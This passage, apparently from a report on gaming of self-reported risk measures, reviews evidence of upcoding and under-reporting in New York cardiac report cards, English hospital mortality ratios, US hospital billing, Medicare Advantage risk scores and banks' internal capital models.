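New York State had encountered both inflated risk and selection two decades earlier. In 1989 its health department began collecting data on deaths and hospital-reported risk factors for every coronary bypass operation. At the end of 1990 it began publishing risk-adjusted death rates, first for hospitals and soon for individual surgeons.

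Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld examined these data in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995). Between 1989 and 1991, the share of patients reported to have COPD rose from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent, and the share with congestive heart failure from 1.7 to 7.6 per cent. Patients' health cannot have changed so fast. Green and Wintfeld estimated that fuller reporting of risk factors explained 41 per cent of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate. Some of the fuller reporting was surely overdue, since 1.7 per cent is an implausibly low rate of heart failure among people who need heart surgery.

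More patients also survived. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied deaths among older patients within 30 days of bypass surgery, without adjusting for anything hospitals had reported. Between 1987 and 1992, the death rate fell 33 per cent in New York and 19 per cent nationwide.

That could still have happened because surgeons turned away the sickest patients. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues tested for this using a measure of illness that surgeons did not influence: how much hospital care each patient had needed in the year before. By that measure, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both had report cards, became healthier relative to those in other states. The researchers then followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, because surgeons cannot select who has one. Treatment became more expensive, and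 the sicker patients did worse. The report cards helped match difficult cases with suitable hospitals, but the researchers judged that they had done harm on balance, at least in the short run.

The health department responded to inflated risk factors by checking samples of medical records and querying hospitals whose figures looked odd. To discourage surgeons from avoiding patients who were very likely to die, it later excluded those in cardiogenic shock from the published rates, so operating on them would not hurt a surgeon's score.

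### Palliative care codes in England

In England the dispute centred on the code for palliative care, which aims to comfort patients rather than cure them. From 2001 a private company, Dr Foster, published a standardised mortality ratio for each hospital, comparing deaths with the number expected. The formula later adjusted for palliative care, because the death of someone admitted to die is weak evidence of the quality of treatment, but each hospital's own staff decided which patients received the code.

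If the formula gives a frail patient with pneumonia a 20 per cent risk of death without the palliative code and 60 per cent with it, a hospital that applies the code to 50 such patients adds 20 expected deaths to its total. Few other codes could raise the total as much. Hospitals began to use the palliative code far more in the late 2000s, and some increased their use much faster than others, which made their mortality ratios hard to compare.

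The National Health Service introduced an official mortality indicator in 2011 that did not adjust for palliative care. It also counted deaths within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital could not improve its score by sending dying patients home. Without the adjustment, a hospital with many palliative beds may look worse than it is, so the health service publishes the share of deaths with a palliative code alongside the score.

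That share grew from under a fifth in 2011–12 to more than a third by 2019–20, although the code no longer improved the official score. Hospitals still had some reason to use it, because Dr Foster's ratio was still in use. But much of the increase probably reflects wider palliative care and better records, which may also explain some of the earlier rise that critics attributed to gaming.

### Severity codes and hospital bills

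Higher payments give American hospitals a much stronger incentive to record more diagnoses than the readmission penalty does. Medicare pays a fixed sum for most stays, equal to the hospital's base rate multiplied by a weight. The main diagnosis or operation places the stay in a group, and most groups have two or three levels of severity with different weights. One secondary diagnosis, such as acute respiratory failure, can move a stay to the top level. Many private insurers pay in a similar way.

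Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues studied 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin for *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (2024). They worked out how hospitals coded patients of a given age, health and length of stay in 2011, then applied those coding patterns to later patients.

| Stays at the top severity level | Per 1,000 residents |
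|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.2 |
| 2019, predicted from earlier coding habits | 19.4 |
| 2019, actual | 24.2 |

The actual rise was 41 per cent, and changes in the patients and their stays explained only 13 per cent. The average stay remained at 4.9 days, which would be surprising if patients had become so much sicker. The researchers linked the unexplained part to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, of which private insurers paid $5.8 billion, Medicare $4.6 billion and Medicaid $1.8 billion.

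They call this an upper bound because some patients may have been sicker in ways the data do not capture, and because they count accurate codes that hospitals had previously left out as upcoding. However, their measure of patients' earlier health also relies partly on diagnosis codes. If hospitals had inflated those codes too, the predicted rise would be too high and the estimate of upcoding too low.

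Heart failure accounted for the largest number of additional top-level stays. Coders recorded a sudden worsening of one chronic form of the disease in 2.7 per cent of heart failure stays in 2016 and 20.6 per cent in 2019. Ordinary pneumonia was also among the five groups with the largest increases. Both conditions are in the readmissions programme, and a diagnosis a hospital records for billing can count towards the patient's risk at the next admission. The readmission score may therefore have risen partly as a by-product of billing, much as Goodhart's money figures moved while banks competed for market share.

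Billing could also explain the difference in Ibrahim's comparison. Traditional Medicare pays critical access hospitals according to their costs, so a severity code does not raise their payment. The exempt hospitals in his study therefore had neither the billing incentive nor the readmission penalty, and the gap between increases of 39 and 20 per cent cannot show which of the two mattered.

Coding diagnoses costs hospitals money as well as bringing it in. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) uses a reform of October 2007 to compare the costs with the revenue. Before the reform, many chronic diseases were enough to qualify a patient for a higher payment. Afterwards, the chart generally had to show a new acute illness or a sudden worsening of an existing one. Of the patients treated in 2006, 77.7 per cent met the old standard, but only 40.3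 per cent would have met the new one.

Under the old standard, hospitals used the top code more often when it paid more. Under the new standard, their use of it depended instead on how easily they could document a case. Hospitals with electronic records increased their use of top codes by 2.0 percentage points relative to hospitals without them, and the increase came entirely from medical patients. Among surgical patients, whose surgeons spend less time on the electronic record, use fell by 1.87 points relative to hospitals without electronic records.

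The researchers conclude that lower coding costs explain hospitals' behaviour after 2007 better than upcoding does. Electronic records could also make an unjustified code easier to support, so lower costs alone do not show that the codes were justified. But the same hospitals also reported more of the preventable complications for which Medicare stopped paying extra in October 2008. Reporting these cost them money, at least at first, which suggests that electronic records made their coding more complete in general.

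Medicare withholds the extra payment for certain infections if the patient caught them in hospital, but pays if the patient arrived with them. Because it relies on the hospital to report which, a hospital can get the payment by misreporting. Hamsa Bastani, Joel Goh and Mohsen Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, compared states with strict and lax rules on reporting medical harm. Under strict rules, hospitals reported more infections caught in hospital and fewer present on admission. Differences in hospital hygiene could explain the first result but hardly the second, because hygiene in the hospital doesn't affect which infections patients have when they arrive.

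Medicare paid for some 60,000 infections a year that were recorded as present on admission. The researchers estimated that about 10,000 of these had begun in the hospital, at a cost of $200 million. A hospital that knowingly recorded such an infection as present on admission was falsifying the record. In other cases, nobody may have tested the patient on arrival, so the coder had to guess.

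## Medicare Advantage: insurers paid by the risk they report

A severity code raises a hospital's payment for a single stay, but in Medicare Advantage a diagnosis from one doctor's visit can raise the insurer's payment for the whole following year. About 35 million people, 55 per cent of those eligible, had this private coverage in 2025, and Medicare will pay their insurers about $615 billion in 2026, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026).

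### From diagnosis to dollars

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sorts diagnosis codes into broader condition categories and publishes a coefficient for each. It also publishes coefficients for age and sex. To set the payment for a member, it adds up the coefficients that apply and makes two corrections:

payment = base rate × (sum of coefficients ÷ normalisation factor) × (1 − coding adjustment)

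Scores in Traditional Medicare drift upwards from year to year, and the normalisation factor brings their average back to 1. The coding adjustment cuts every private insurer's scores by the same percentage, because these insurers record more diagnoses than Traditional Medicare does.

CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) sets the factor at 1.079 and the adjustment at 5.9 per cent for 2027. The following example uses the projected average cost of a person in Traditional Medicare, $1,297.74 a month or about $15,573 a year, as the base rate. For a woman of 67 who lives at home and does not have Medicaid, the model that CMS (2023) adopted for 2024 and still uses adds 0.330 for age and sex and 0.166 for a diagnosis of diabetes.

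| | No diagnosis | Diabetes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.166 |
| Sum of coefficients | 0.330 | 0.496 |
| Score after both corrections | 0.288 | 0.433 |
| Payment for the year | $4,482 | $6,736 |

The diagnosis is worth about $2,250 a year, so an insurer that added it for 5,000 members would collect about $11 million. Each year's payments depend on visits from the year before, so an insurer collects nothing in 2027 for a lifelong condition that no doctor recorded in 2026.

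The actual base rate varies with the county and the insurer's bid, which is its price for covering a person of average risk. CMS compares the bid with a local benchmark. An insurer that bids below the benchmark receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it spends mostly on extra benefits that attract members.

MedPAC illustrates the effect of coding with three plans that cover identical people at a cost of $900 a month. The first has an average score of 0.97 and a rebate of $15 per member. The second records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and its rebate to $52. The third codes like the first but has the top quality rating, which raises its rebate to $49, slightly less than the extra coding does.

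### How insurers find diagnoses

An insurer can search its data for members who probably have a condition that no doctor has recorded that year. A prescription for insulin, for example, suggests diabetes. Some insurers then send the doctor a form listing the suspected conditions, and pay for each completed form or each code submitted. Others own the doctor's practice, or pay it a share of the premium so that its income rises with the risk score.

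In a working paper that MedPAC cites, Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice. Their risk scores rose by 25 per cent within two years and by 35 per cent within five. The patients did not use more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise, so worsening health is unlikely to explain the increase.

Insurers also rely on health risk assessments, in which a clinician reviews a list of possible conditions with the member at a yearly check-up or on a home visit arranged by the insurer. For 2022, MedPAC found 5.7 million diagnoses, counted by condition category, that appeared on an assessment although no doctor or hospital treated the condition that year. These diagnoses brought insurers $15 billion in 2023. About 80 per cent of that money came from check-ups and the rest from home visits.

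In a chart review, the insurer's staff read the notes of past visits and look for conditions missing from the doctor's bill. Another 9.0 million diagnoses from 2022 came only from chart reviews and brought in $24 billion. MedPAC puts the combined total at $34 billion, presumably because some diagnoses belong to both categories. That is about half of the effect of extra coding in Medicare Advantage.

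### Unrecorded, untreated and unsupported conditions

Some of the added diagnoses are real conditions that the doctor treated but left off the bill. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the procedures they perform, so they have little reason to list every illness. Medicare still overpays when an insurer adds the missing code.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have kidney disease, which adds $5,000 to a basic cost of $10,000, but doctors in Traditional Medicare record it for only 100 of them. A formula fitted to those records pays $15,000 for each person with a recorded diagnosis. It pays about $10,556 for everyone else, because their average cost includes the care of the 100 patients whose disease nobody recorded. An insurer that covered the same people and recorded all 200 cases would collect $11.44 million for care that costs $11 million.

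Other conditions are real but untreated. If a home visit finds heart disease and no doctor treats it, the insurer collects money for care that nobody provides. MedPAC favors no longer counting diagnoses that appear only on an assessment. Its figures for these diagnoses probably include some that led to treatment, since a condition found in December may be treated in January, after the year MedPAC examined.

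A diagnosis is unsupported if the patient's chart lacks adequate evidence for it. It may come from the patient's mistaken recollection or from an illness that ended years ago. Submitting it is falsification if the insurer knows it is untrue.

Laboratory results help to separate real illness from coding. Oseran and colleagues, whose study MedPAC summarises, used test results and medical records to compare people of the same age and sex in Medicare Advantage and Traditional Medicare. Obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage, though diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that insurers reported obesity 96 per cent more often than Traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often. Higher rates of these conditions therefore can't explain the extra codes. The codes may still be true, because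 doctors in Traditional Medicare often have no reason to record a patient's obesity.

### Separating coding from healthier enrolment

Average scores in the two kinds of coverage are a poor guide to coding, because people choose their coverage and healthier people may choose differently. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, got round this by studying the average score of everyone in a county, whichever coverage they had. Suppose that private coverage adds *k* to a person's score, and that a share *p* of the county's residents have it. Then:

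county average = average if everyone had Traditional Medicare + *k* × *p*

When healthy people switch to private insurers, each group's average changes, but the first term on the right stays the same because it covers all residents. If the county average rises as the private share grows, the slope gives *k*. If *k* is 0.1, the county average would rise by 0.02 as the private share grew from 20 to 40 per cent.

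Geruso and Layton estimated that people's risk scores were 6 to 16 per cent higher in private plans than they would have been in Traditional Medicare. Coding was more intense where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, which fits the later findings on corporate practices. The estimate would be too high if people in the counties where private coverage grew fastest also became sicker for unrelated reasons.

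### The $76 billion estimate

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend 14 per cent more on private plans' members in 2026 than it would if the same people had Traditional Medicare. Extra coding accounts for less than a third of the excess:

| Component | Effect on spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Difference before allowing for selection and coding | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +$57 billion |
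| Extra coding left after the 5.9 per cent adjustment | +$22 billion |
| Total | +$76 billion |

Favourable selection means that private plans attract people who cost less than their scores predict. MedPAC measures it by taking people who switched from Traditional Medicare and comparing their costs before the switch with what their scores predicted. It estimates that private plan members as a group would have cost 9 per cent less than predicted in 2023 had they been in Traditional Medicare. Much of this may not be gaming, because people who dislike going to the doctor may mind a restricted choice of doctors less. But insurers can also design benefits that deter people who cost more than their scores predict.

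To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and type of residence (at home or in an institution) are equally sick on average in private plans and traditional Medicare. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. On this basis, it projects that private plans' scores will be 10 per cent too high in 2026, or 4 per cent after the adjustment.

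Insurers dispute MedPAC's figures. An industry statement reported in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026) says that MedPAC misstates spending and ignores the programme's value to members. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which lobbies for the programme, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5 to 2 per cent, well below even MedPAC's 4 per cent. A review by the USC Schaeffer Center notes that the total spending gap also reflects rules set by Congress, such as quality bonuses and higher benchmarks in low-cost counties.

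The easiest part of the coding estimate to challenge is its assumption that private members are as healthy as other people of their age. If they are sicker, MedPAC counts real illness as coding, and if they are healthier, it underestimates coding. However, studies using other methods give slightly higher figures than MedPAC's. Jacobs and Layton followed people as they switched and estimated extra coding at 18.6 per cent for 2021, and Kronick and colleagues estimated it at 17.4 per cent.

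The insurers' bids offer another check. Taken at face value, they imply that private plans spend 28 per cent less on medical care than Traditional Medicare would. Three recent studies found savings of 12 to 16 per cent, though two of them used small and unrepresentative samples. With MedPAC's corrections, the bids imply savings of 18 per cent, much closer to the studies' findings.

MedPAC's forecasts are less reliable than its estimates for past years. In March 2025 it projected extra coding of about 16 per cent for that year. A year later, once it had the first scores from a new payment model, it lowered the figure to 12 per cent.

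### A flat cut and a new model

The coding adjustment began in 2010 at 3.41 per cent. Congress later set a minimum, which has been 5.9 per cent since 2018. CMS may impose a larger cut but never has, and it judged the minimum sufficient again for 2027.

A flat cut recovers money but does little to discourage coding, because insurers still receive 94.1 per cent of what they would otherwise be paid for each added diagnosis. It also penalises the insurers that code least. In 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight organisations had scores more than 20 per cent above those in Traditional Medicare.

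The new model, V28, changed the value of particular diagnoses. McDermott's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement* explains that CMS and its clinical experts looked for conditions that private insurers recorded much more often than Traditional Medicare did, and where doctors had discretion over the code. CMS then removed some of these categories and gave others equal payment values. Insurers no longer receive extra payment for angina, or chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. In the fifth of private contracts with the most coding, it had been recorded 2.5 times as often as in Traditional Medicare.

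Insurers had recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often than Traditional Medicare and the complicated forms far more often. V28 gives all three diabetes categories the same coefficient, so the insurer's payment for the 67-year-old woman in the example does not change if a doctor notes that diabetes has damaged her nerves.

CMS phased in V28 between 2024 and 2026. MedPAC calculates that in 2024 private plans' scores would have been about 18 per cent too high under the old model and 9 per cent too high under V28. Extra coding fell by an average of 23.3 percentage points at the organisations with the most of it, above 25 per cent, and hardly changed at those that coded less than Traditional Medicare. The effect varied more among organisations in the middle. Three that had extra coding of 14.5 to 14.9 per cent under the old model had 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 per cent under V28.

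These figures may overstate how well V28 works. Scores for 2024 depend on diagnoses from 2023, and CMS did not complete the model until the end of March 2023. Most of the drop therefore comes from deleting codes that insurers had already collected, before they had much time to look for others that still raised payments. When CMS removed heavily coded diagnoses from an earlier model, extra coding grew faster between 2014 and 2015. MedPAC's projections for 2025 and 2026 do not explicitly account for such a response.

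### Lower bids and record rebates

On average, insurers lowered their bids rather than pass the loss on to their members. Bids fell from about 98 per cent of the cost of Traditional Medicare in 2024 to 95 per cent in 2026. Rebates reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026, although Medicare's excess payment had fallen from 21 per cent in 2023 to 14 per cent.

This weakens the argument that more accurate payment must reduce members' benefits, at least for a cut of this size. Some insurers may have become more efficient, and others may have accepted less profit. The bids cannot show which happened, because an insurer that owns its doctors' practices can report part of its profit as medical spending. Averages may also hide places where benefits got worse.

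CMS (2026) expects the underlying trend in coding to raise private insurers' risk scores by a further 2.45 per cent in 2027. But scores in Traditional Medicare also rose, by about 2 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and normalisation cancels growth common to both.

### Diagnoses without a visit

From 2027, CMS will ignore most diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, in which the insurer does not identify the visit where the diagnosis was made. Insurers submitted 88.8 million such records in 2023. CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, provider and date, allowing dates to differ by up to three days, and found no match for about 85 per cent. It expects the change to save $6.84 billion in 2027. Insurers can still submit unlinked records for members who came from another private insurer, since they may have trouble obtaining the old visit data.

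AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported limits on these records but objected to the combined effect of the changes CMS proposed for 2027. CMS then dropped one of those changes, which would have updated V28 with more recent data.

The saving depends on what insurers do with the 88.8 million records. One commenter warned that insurers could recover the money by linking the diagnoses to visits. CMS replied that the rule was meant to make the data verifiable, regardless of the effect on scores. Linking a diagnosis is the correct response if a doctor made it at a visit. Insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit their data. Linked chart reviews and health risk assessments still count toward scores.

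### Settlements over unsupported codes

The False Claims Act allows the government to recover money from anyone who knowingly submits false claims or causes others to submit them. Whistleblowers who bring a case receive a share of the money recovered. In January 2026, five affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over unsupported diagnoses, of which the whistleblowers will get about $95 million. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, this was the largest settlement over risk scores in Medicare Advantage. Earlier settlements it lists include one for $172 million with Cigna in 2023.

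In March Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle government allegations, Reuters reported in *Aetna pays $117.7M to settle DOJ claims it defrauded Medicare* (2026). The government alleged that the insurer had submitted false codes for morbid obesity between 2018 and 2023. It also accused Aetna of failing to withdraw inaccurate codes and of certifying its data as sound, according to RACmonitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Morbid obesity is an unusually easy diagnosis to check, because most charts contain the patient's height and weight.

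Prosecutors have also pursued the companies that supply insurers with diagnoses. In March 2025 Seoul Medical Group, a California provider, and related parties agreed to pay more than $62 million over spinal diagnoses. The screening company HealthFair, its founder, and Matrix, which assesses members for insurers, agreed to pay a combined $56.5 million, according to the Department of Justice.

In August 2026 a provider group serving The Villages, a retirement community in Florida, settled for $541.5 million, nearly as much as Kaiser did. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026) reports that the case covered codes from 2020 to 2024 and that the group received credit for self-disclosure. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026) links the recent cases to contracts under which doctors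 share the insurer's financial risk. These contracts give doctors who write diagnoses much the same incentive as the insurers that submit them.

Kaiser, Aetna and the Villages group will pay about $1.2 billion in total for conduct over several years. MedPAC estimates the cost of extra coding at $22 billion in 2026 alone. Many of the diagnoses behind the $22 billion may be true, and the Act covers only false claims, so the gap does not show that most offenders escape. Federal audits that compare codes with charts likewise catch only diagnoses the charts don't support.

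### AI chart review and AI scribes

Most charts contain nothing new to bill for, so reviewers waste much of their effort. Some insurers and their suppliers use AI to pick the charts most likely to raise revenue, according to MedPAC, which cites material that two suppliers published in 2020. Suppose it costs $20 to read a chart, and one chart in 50 yields a diagnosis worth $2,250. The review then brings in an average of $45 a chart. If software selects charts of which one in ten yields such a diagnosis, the average rises to $225.

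Software that searches medical charts makes it cheaper to find diagnoses that are true but unrecorded, without anyone having to invent one. The danger depends on what insurers use it to find. Several lawsuits allege that insurers reviewed charts to add codes but not to check the codes they had already submitted. Software trained to find missing revenue would repeat that bias on a larger scale, although an insurer could use similar software to find codes it should withdraw.

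AI scribes work at an earlier stage, listening to the consultation and drafting the doctor's note. A fuller note gives coders more information to code from, even if nobody has set up the scribe to increase payment. Electronic records seem to have had a similar effect in hospitals.

It is unclear how much scribes have raised insurers' scores. MedPAC's latest breakdown of where the extra diagnoses come from uses records from 2022, before scribes were common. In Traditional Medicare, scores rose by an average of 1.8 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with about 1 per cent before the pandemic. Scribes may have contributed, but the fastest growth, 2.5 per cent, came between 2021 and 2022, too early for them to have had much effect.

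A better test would compare diagnoses that affect payment with those that do not, in the same practices, before and after they adopt a scribe. If the scribe only makes notes more complete, both kinds should increase. A much larger rise in the diagnoses that affect payment would suggest that someone had set up the scribe, or trained the doctors who use it, to raise the score.

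## Banks that calculate their own risk scores

Bank regulators delegate more than Medicare Advantage does, where insurers report the diagnoses but the government fits the model. A large bank can build the model that predicts which borrowers will default, run it on its own data, and use the results to calculate how much capital it must hold. Supervisors have to approve the model, but the bank knows far more about the loans than they do. AI developers that evaluate their own models have a similar advantage over outsiders.

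Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like, partly because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout make borrowing cheap for them. Unlike insurers, which gain when their members look sick, banks gain when their borrowers look sound.

### From a default probability to a capital requirement

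The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, first tied capital to risk in 1988. Its rules, known as Basel I, sorted assets into a few classes with fixed risk weights. Required capital was 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, so for a single loan:

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

A loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so €100 million of lending required €8 million of capital however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer them.

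Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks choose between a standard approach, which kept the fixed weight for most company loans, and an internal ratings-based approach. Under the internal approach, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the Committee's formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates other inputs, such as how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The banks' models rely mainly on companies' accounts but can also use judgements about, for example, the quality of a firm's managers.

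If a bank puts a company's probability of default at 0.49 per cent, the formula gives a weight of about 73 per cent, and an unsecured loan of €100 million requires €5.85 million of capital. At 0.38 per cent, the weight is 65 per cent and the requirement is €5.19 million. Lowering the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point frees €660,000 of capital. The same reduction frees more capital on loans to the safest borrowers, because the formula is steepest at low probabilities.

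### Two sets of loans in the same German banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change using the German central bank's loan register. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones applied to use internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years, and only after the bank had used a model internally for at least three years.

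During those years the same bank had some company loans under the internal approach and others still under the standard one. It reported default probabilities for both, but those probabilities affected its capital requirements only for loans under the internal approach.

| Company loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Standard approach | Internal approach |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
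| Defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average weight under the internal formula | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The period began with a recession, when models fitted to past data tend to predict too few defaults. But the banks also underestimated defaults on loans under the internal approach in every year of the recovery. Their default predictions for the other loans were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards.

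The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from several of these banks at once. A company that defaults on one loan generally counts as defaulting on all of them, so every lender is estimating the same probability. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital.

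The underestimates were largest where they reduced required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported probabilities of default, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. Using the actual rate would have raised the capital required on the unsecured part of these loans from 1.9 to 6.1 per cent. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by their estimates puts those that are too low by chance in the bottom group. If honest errors were the only cause, the estimates in the top group should have been too high, but they were also too low, though by much less.

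Banks with little capital also gave the same company a lower probability of default than banks with plenty did. Behn and colleagues calculate that if capital requirements for all loans under the internal approach had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76 per cent over the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. Meanwhile, the 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that kept to the standard approach.

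When a portfolio moved to the internal approach, the estimates for existing loans hardly changed, so banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. But by 2010, the shortfall in predicted defaults was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The researchers suspect that banks left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify. For example, a loan officer who hears that a company is about to lose its main customer can leave that out without entering a false figure.

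### What the interest rates suggest

The banks charged more on the loans they rated safer, even to the same company in the same year. If they had believed their own estimates, they should have charged less. Most likely, the people who set the prices expected more defaults than their bank had reported to its supervisor.

The higher interest also counts against a more innocent explanation, which is that the bank with the most optimistic model may win a customer by offering the cheapest loan. That bank's risk estimate would tend to be too low even if nobody intended it, but the bank would charge lower interest.

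Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the models were too rigid. Supervisors discouraged banks from overriding an approved model too often, but loan officers could change prices freely, so a bank might have charged for a risk that its model could not include. Behn and colleagues reply that the mismatch between risk weights and losses was greater under the advanced version, where banks had more discretion. That comparison is weak, because the differences often lose statistical significance under stricter controls, and in three of the five years banks underestimated defaults more under the simpler version. However, rigid models would not explain why banks short of capital reported the lowest default probabilities.

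The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which was possible for only about 4 per cent of their observations. Supervisors did not see the rates either and could not have made the same check. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud.

### Trading losses when capital is low

Banks also use their own models to set capital for their trading. The usual measure is value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the rules at the time, a bank held capital equal to three times its value at risk over ten days. Supervisors counted exceptions, the days on which losses exceeded the bank's own daily figure. They could raise the multiplier once a bank had five exceptions in a year, to a maximum of four at ten exceptions.

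This penalty was small compared with the possible gain. Suppose an honest estimate is €100 million, which requires €300 million of capital. A bank that reports €75 million needs only €225 million. If supervisors later apply the maximum multiplier, its requirement rises to €300 million, the same as if it had reported honestly. The bank still faces closer scrutiny, but it has been able to use the freed capital in the meantime, perhaps when it most needed it.

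Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly reports by large American, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, meaning days when losses exceed the bank's own risk estimate. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter.

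The crisis could have drained banks' capital and made their models inaccurate at the same time, without any bank gaming its scores. To test this, the researchers compared banks just above and just below the threshold of five exceptions. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank that has just passed the threshold already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. One more exception is unlikely to mean a much worse model, although a run of bad luck or volatile markets can carry over into the next quarter. Low capital was also more strongly linked to exceptions above the threshold, which bad luck alone would not explain.

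Reported value at risk also responded less to recent market swings when a bank was short of capital. Banks choose how to estimate volatility, and some may have used that freedom to keep the figure down.

### Better information and different loans

The main argument for internal models is that a bank knows its borrowers and can assess their risk better than any table of fixed weights. The German data partly support this, since the models already in use for capital were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not than the models still awaiting approval. But a model can rank borrowers well and still get their probabilities of default wrong. If a bank halves every estimated probability, the ranking stays the same and the capital requirement falls.

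Differences in average risk weights between banks are poor evidence of gaming on their own, because one bank may lend to safer customers than another. In 2013 the Basel Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights among large banks to real differences in the risk of their assets. A supervisor who treated every low average as suspicious would therefore accuse many careful lenders.

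In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loans by studying syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially when it was large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, so they seem to have contained less information.

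### Scoring the same portfolio

Supervisors can make a similar comparison by giving every bank the same list of borrowers and asking for its model's predictions. Any differences in the predictions must then come from the models or from the banks' information about the borrowers.

In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee compared how 32 international banks rated the risk of loans to governments, banks and large companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, the differences could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though for 22 of the 32 banks the effect was within one point. The EU has since made such comparisons a regular part of supervision.

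Comparing banks' estimates for a common list of borrowers identifies outliers, but an outlier may be right. If every bank underestimates defaults by half, none will stand out. Comparing the estimates with later defaults would address this, but large companies and governments default so rarely that building a useful record can take many years. The list also has to consist of borrowers that many banks know, so it leaves out most small firms, for which a bank's private judgement matters more.

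### The output floor

A floor limits how much a bank can gain from its model, whether or not anyone can show that the model is wrong. Under the reforms the Basel Committee completed in 2017, the bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights, and then uses:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal figure) and (72.5% × standard figure)

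If a bank's internal figure is 50 and the standard figure is 100, the floor raises the figure it must use to 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank then needs capital of 5.8 instead of 4. Cutting its internal figure to 40 would not reduce that amount. But a bank with the same standard figure that would honestly calculate an internal figure of 90 can still cut it to 72.5 and keep the full saving.

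The floor would probably not have corrected much of the German shortfall on company loans. Loans under the internal approach had an average weight of 49 per cent, against 61.6 per cent for loans still under the standard approach, which had about as much collateral. The internal average was about 80 per cent of the standard one, above the floor. This comparison is rough because the floor applies to a bank's total, not to each type of loan. A separate minimum of 0.05 per cent for each company's default probability would have helped even less, since the average for the lowest quarter of loans was already 0.06 per cent.

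The floor also affects honest banks. A bank whose loans are safe enough to justify a figure of 50 must still hold capital as if the figure were 72.5. It can swap them for somewhat riskier loans with the same standard weight without holding more capital, which is the incentive that Basel II was meant to remove. *Model based capital regulation* (2025), a later review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, nevertheless stresses the advantages of simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital against total assets regardless of risk. A leverage ratio leaves no default estimate to manipulate, but it gives banks even more reason to choose risky assets.

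### The floor in late 2026

In the EU, the output floor took effect in January 2025 at 50 per cent. It is 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some transitional relief until the end of 2032. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) estimates that risk charges will eventually rise by 8 per cent on average.

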